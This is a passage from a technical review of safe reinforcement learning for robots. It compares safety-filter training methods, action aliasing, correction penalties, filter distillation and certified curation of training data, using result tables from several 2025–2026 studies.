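*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence for training with the filter on. In its simulated game, one four-legged robot attacks a line and another defends it. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained policies with four common safety methods, then tested them with and without a learned filter. Their own method trains the policy with that filter on from the start.

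| Training method | Wins, no filter | Wins, filter | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the episode at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| CPO | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| Training behind the filter | – | 77.5% | – | 87.9% |

Adding the filter after training made three of the four methods lose more often. Wu and colleagues say this is because these policies keep proposing actions that the filter has to override. The methods differ in more than the filter, so the table isolates its effect less cleanly than the FAITH comparison does. Even the best method had a violation in 12% of games. Wu and colleagues extend the optimality theorem to two-player games, but again only for perfect filters. They list guarantees for imperfect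 filters as an open problem.

### Action aliasing

Suppose a filter caps a robot's speed at 3, the best speed is 2, and the reward is −(speed − 2)². Proposals of 4, 7 and 10 all lead to a speed of 3 and a reward of −1. A policy that proposes 7 learns nothing from trying 6 or 8, because the speed and reward stay the same. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. It arises whenever a filter moves different rejected proposals to the same acceptable action.

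The filter's effect on training depends on where the designer puts it. If the filter is part of the environment, the critic predicts reward from the *proposed* speed, and the policy moves its proposals in the direction that raises the prediction. The true reward is flat for proposed speeds above 3, but the trained critic only approximates it, so the prediction usually has some slope there, which may or may not point the right way.

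The filter can instead be the last layer of the policy. The critic then predicts reward from the *executed* speed, and by the chain rule the learning signal is

(slope of the critic at the executed speed) × (change in executed speed per unit change in proposed speed).

At a speed of 3, the first factor is −2, which would correctly push the policy toward slowing down. But the second factor is zero, so the signal never reaches the policy. When an action has several components, only the part of the signal in the direction of the correction disappears.

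Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable value is the same whether the filter is inside the policy or in the environment. In their experiments, aliasing did more damage when the filter was inside the policy, but with a suitable remedy that placement matched or beat the other in a range of tasks. Putting the filter in the environment still seems the better default, because it works with any learning algorithm and doesn't require a filter that can pass a learning signal back.

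The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. With a penalty of 0.5 per unit, a proposal of 7 scores −1 − 0.5 × 4 = −3, a proposal of 4 scores −1.5, and a proposal of 3 scores −1. Lowering the proposal now raises the score, and below 3 the ordinary reward leads the policy to 2. With a perfect filter, the penalty doesn't change the best achievable return, because a policy that proposes only safe actions never incurs it. Markgraf and colleagues note that in earlier work, proportional penalties often did better than constant penalties or none. For a filter inside the policy, a similar term goes into the policy's training objective.

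Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, avoid the abrupt switch by blending the proposal with the action of a trusted safe controller:

executed action = (1 − m) × proposed action + m × safe action

The weight m rises toward 1 as danger increases. As long as m is below 1, the executed action still changes with the proposal, so the policy still gets some learning signal. The blend also reduces random exploration near danger. At m = 0.5, the executed action has a quarter of the proposal's variance.

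A blend can still be unacceptable. If the proposal is 10 and the safe speed is 0, m = 0.5 gives a speed of 5, which is above the cap. Meeting the cap requires an m of at least 0.7. Cao and colleagues choose m to keep the probability of an unsafe action below a tolerance, using an approximation of how the safety margin changes between the two actions. Their method also requires a safe controller that works in every state.

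### Which action the critic learns from

A filtered step has both a proposed and an executed action, and training the critic on either can cause errors. A critic trained only on executed actions has no data on rejected ones and may overestimate their value. Many algorithms improve the policy by searching for the proposal with the highest predicted value, so they can select a rejected action because of that overestimate.

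If the critic trains on proposed actions, it gives a rejected action the value of its replacement. In the four-action example, suppose the filter replaces A and B with C, the best remaining action. The critic then learns that A, B and C are all worth 6. Those values are correct while the filter is running, but they don't train the policy to prefer C, so the policy may take A if the filter is switched off.

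### Whether the policy comes to depend on the filter

A policy trained behind a filter may never learn to be safe by itself. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) tested this in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, using teams of simulated robots that had to cross an arena with obstacles in the middle. During training, a filter corrected the whole team's actions and prevented every collision. The researchers then removed the filter. In the table, "collisions" is the share of episodes with at least one collision, and "goals" is the share of robots that reached their destination. Each figure comes from three training runs with 100 test episodes each.

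| Training method | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC behind the filter | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| The same, with penalties | 44.0% | 11.4% | – | – |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Distillation | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| Implicit Q-learning and distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

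The objection is clearly right about SAC. The task penalized collisions, but the filter prevented them all, so the policy never incurred the penalty.

The second row adds a penalty for the filter's corrections and another for proposals that approach an obstacle or robot too fast. Collisions fell by more than half, but few robots reached their goals. Even with the filter kept on, robots reached at most 13% of goals, so the penalties themselves were the problem. Gadipudi and colleagues explain that every route through a crowded crossing comes close to something. The same penalties worked well with a single robot, which collided in 2.7% of episodes and reached 99.0% of its goals.

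*Implicit Q-learning* avoids evaluating the critic on actions outside the data. The policy learns to imitate the executed actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected. This method removed most of the collisions with three robots but did not remove any with 16, because the filtered training data contained no near-collisions in crowded conditions.

*Distillation* supplies those situations artificially:

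1. Create states in which robots are close to an obstacle, a wall or each other and moving toward it, and mix them with states from training.
2. Give the filter a simple proposal that heads for the goal, and record its correction.
3. Train the policy to produce the corrected action in that state.

None of this requires running the robots into danger, because the program only computes what the filter would do.

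When each robot sensed only its surroundings, the combined method had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes across both types of motion and three arrangements of robots and obstacles. But those episodes were spread over 18 trained policies, so any one policy could still collide in up to 3% of episodes. When the policy observed the whole scene, it collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most difficult arrangement. On real miniature drones without a filter, 17 of 18 flights had no contact. In the other flight, the policy steered two drones into each other.

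For robots whose velocity the policy sets directly, there is also a bound on how close they can get to an obstacle. Let h be the robot's distance to the obstacle minus a safety buffer. The filter requires h to shrink no faster than αh. If the policy exceeds that rate by at most ν, then h never falls below −ν/α, because at that point the filter requires the robot to move away at speed ν, which cancels the error. With the paper's α of 3 per second and a buffer of 7.5 cm, the robot doesn't hit the obstacle as long as ν stays below 22.5 cm per second.

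Small errors therefore don't build up over time. Bounding the *probability* of a collision also requires assuming that the artificial states cover the situations the robots will meet. For robots with momentum, like those in the table, the bound can use up nearly the whole buffer, so Gadipudi and colleagues rely on tests instead.

A policy's dependence on the filter matters even if the filter always stays on, because a policy that proposes more unacceptable actions will also get more of them past an imperfect filter. Designers should therefore record how often the filter rejects proposals and test the policy in simulation without the filter.

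### Changing the training data

A policy that learns from recorded episodes may propose dangerous actions because the records contain them. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, filter the records before training:

1. People compare pairs of short clips and choose the safer one. A network learns from these choices to score states.
2. Each episode gets the average score of its states.
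3. For 200 random episodes, someone records whether total cost went over the budget.
4. A statistical test starts with the 15% of episodes that score highest and then tries larger selections in a fixed order. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last selection that passed.
5. The policy learns to imitate the selected episodes.

In the main setting, the target is at most 25% over-budget episodes in the selection, and the procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection that exceeds this limit. For example, if the first selection contains 30 of the 200 labelled episodes, it passes only if at most four of them are over budget. If even the first selection fails, the procedure issues no certificate and uses a cautious selection instead.

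The next table compares three ways to choose the episodes to imitate on seven of the 15 simulated tasks. Each cell gives the reward, then the average cost. The cost budget is 20 for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Swimmer and 25 for the others.

| Task | All episodes | Only episodes within budget | Certified Safety Curation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,596 / 106 | 2,170 / 3 | 2,124 / 3 |
| Hopper | 993 / 131 | 365 / 18 | 998 / 3 |
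| Swimmer | 120 / 92 | 119 / 37 | 116 / 59 |
| PointGoal1 | 17.5 / 36.9 | 10.4 / 12.6 | 7.2 / 8.7 |
| PointGoal2 | 15.0 / 76.6 | 7.1 / 21.4 | 6.2 / 20.8 |
| PointButton1 | 7.5 / 50.9 | 1.6 / 19.9 | −0.1 / 14.3 |
| PointCircle2 | 42.0 / 158.8 | 36.8 / 44.2 | 35.8 / 87.2 |

Average cost was within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks. Imitating only the episodes known to be within budget also met the budget on 12, but it requires a label for every episode. CDT, which needs the cost of every step, met the budget on five. Only four tasks received a certificate. When Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT on selections from those four, all 36 runs stayed within budget.

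The certificate covers only the training data, so the resulting policy can still exceed the budget. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were over budget, but the resulting policy had nearly three times the allowed average cost. The chance that a given certificate is wrong can also exceed 10%. On Ant, the procedure issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated trials, and all of those certificates were wrong.

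This is weak protection against rare disasters. A quarter of the training episodes may be over budget, and a stricter target of 5% produced no certificates. The experiments also used a simulated cost function instead of people to compare clips, so the results don't show how well real judgements would work. Curation may still be useful before adding a filter, since a policy trained on fewer dangerous actions should propose fewer of them. But removing the dangerous episodes may also remove examples of recovering from danger, a gap that distillation fills.

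### Choosing among the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Training behind a perfect filter | Exact knowledge of which actions are safe | No failures, and in the limit the best return of any policy that never fails |
| Training behind a learned filter | Examples of harm, usually from a simulator | Nothing formal |
| Penalty on corrections | A well-chosen weight | Nothing beyond the filter's own guarantee |
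| Blending with a safe controller | A safe controller for every state | An approximate limit on the chance of an unsafe action |
| Distillation | A filter that can label artificial states | A bound on lost safety margin, for simple motion and small copying errors |
| Certified Safety Curation | Recorded episodes, comparisons and 200 labels | A limit on the share of over-budget episodes in the training data |

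If the filter will always be available, the best starting point is to train the policy behind it with a modest penalty on corrections, and to keep the filter on after training. Distillation is also useful when the filter could fail or is too slow to run. For a team of 20 robots, Gadipudi and colleagues' joint filter took 16.9 milliseconds per step, while each robot's own policy took 0.6 milliseconds. Where speed isn't a problem, a designer can distill the filter into the policy and still leave the filter running.

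Training changes the policy's proposals, so the designer also has to recalibrate the limit afterwards or test the finished policy and filter together, as in the Koopman filter study.
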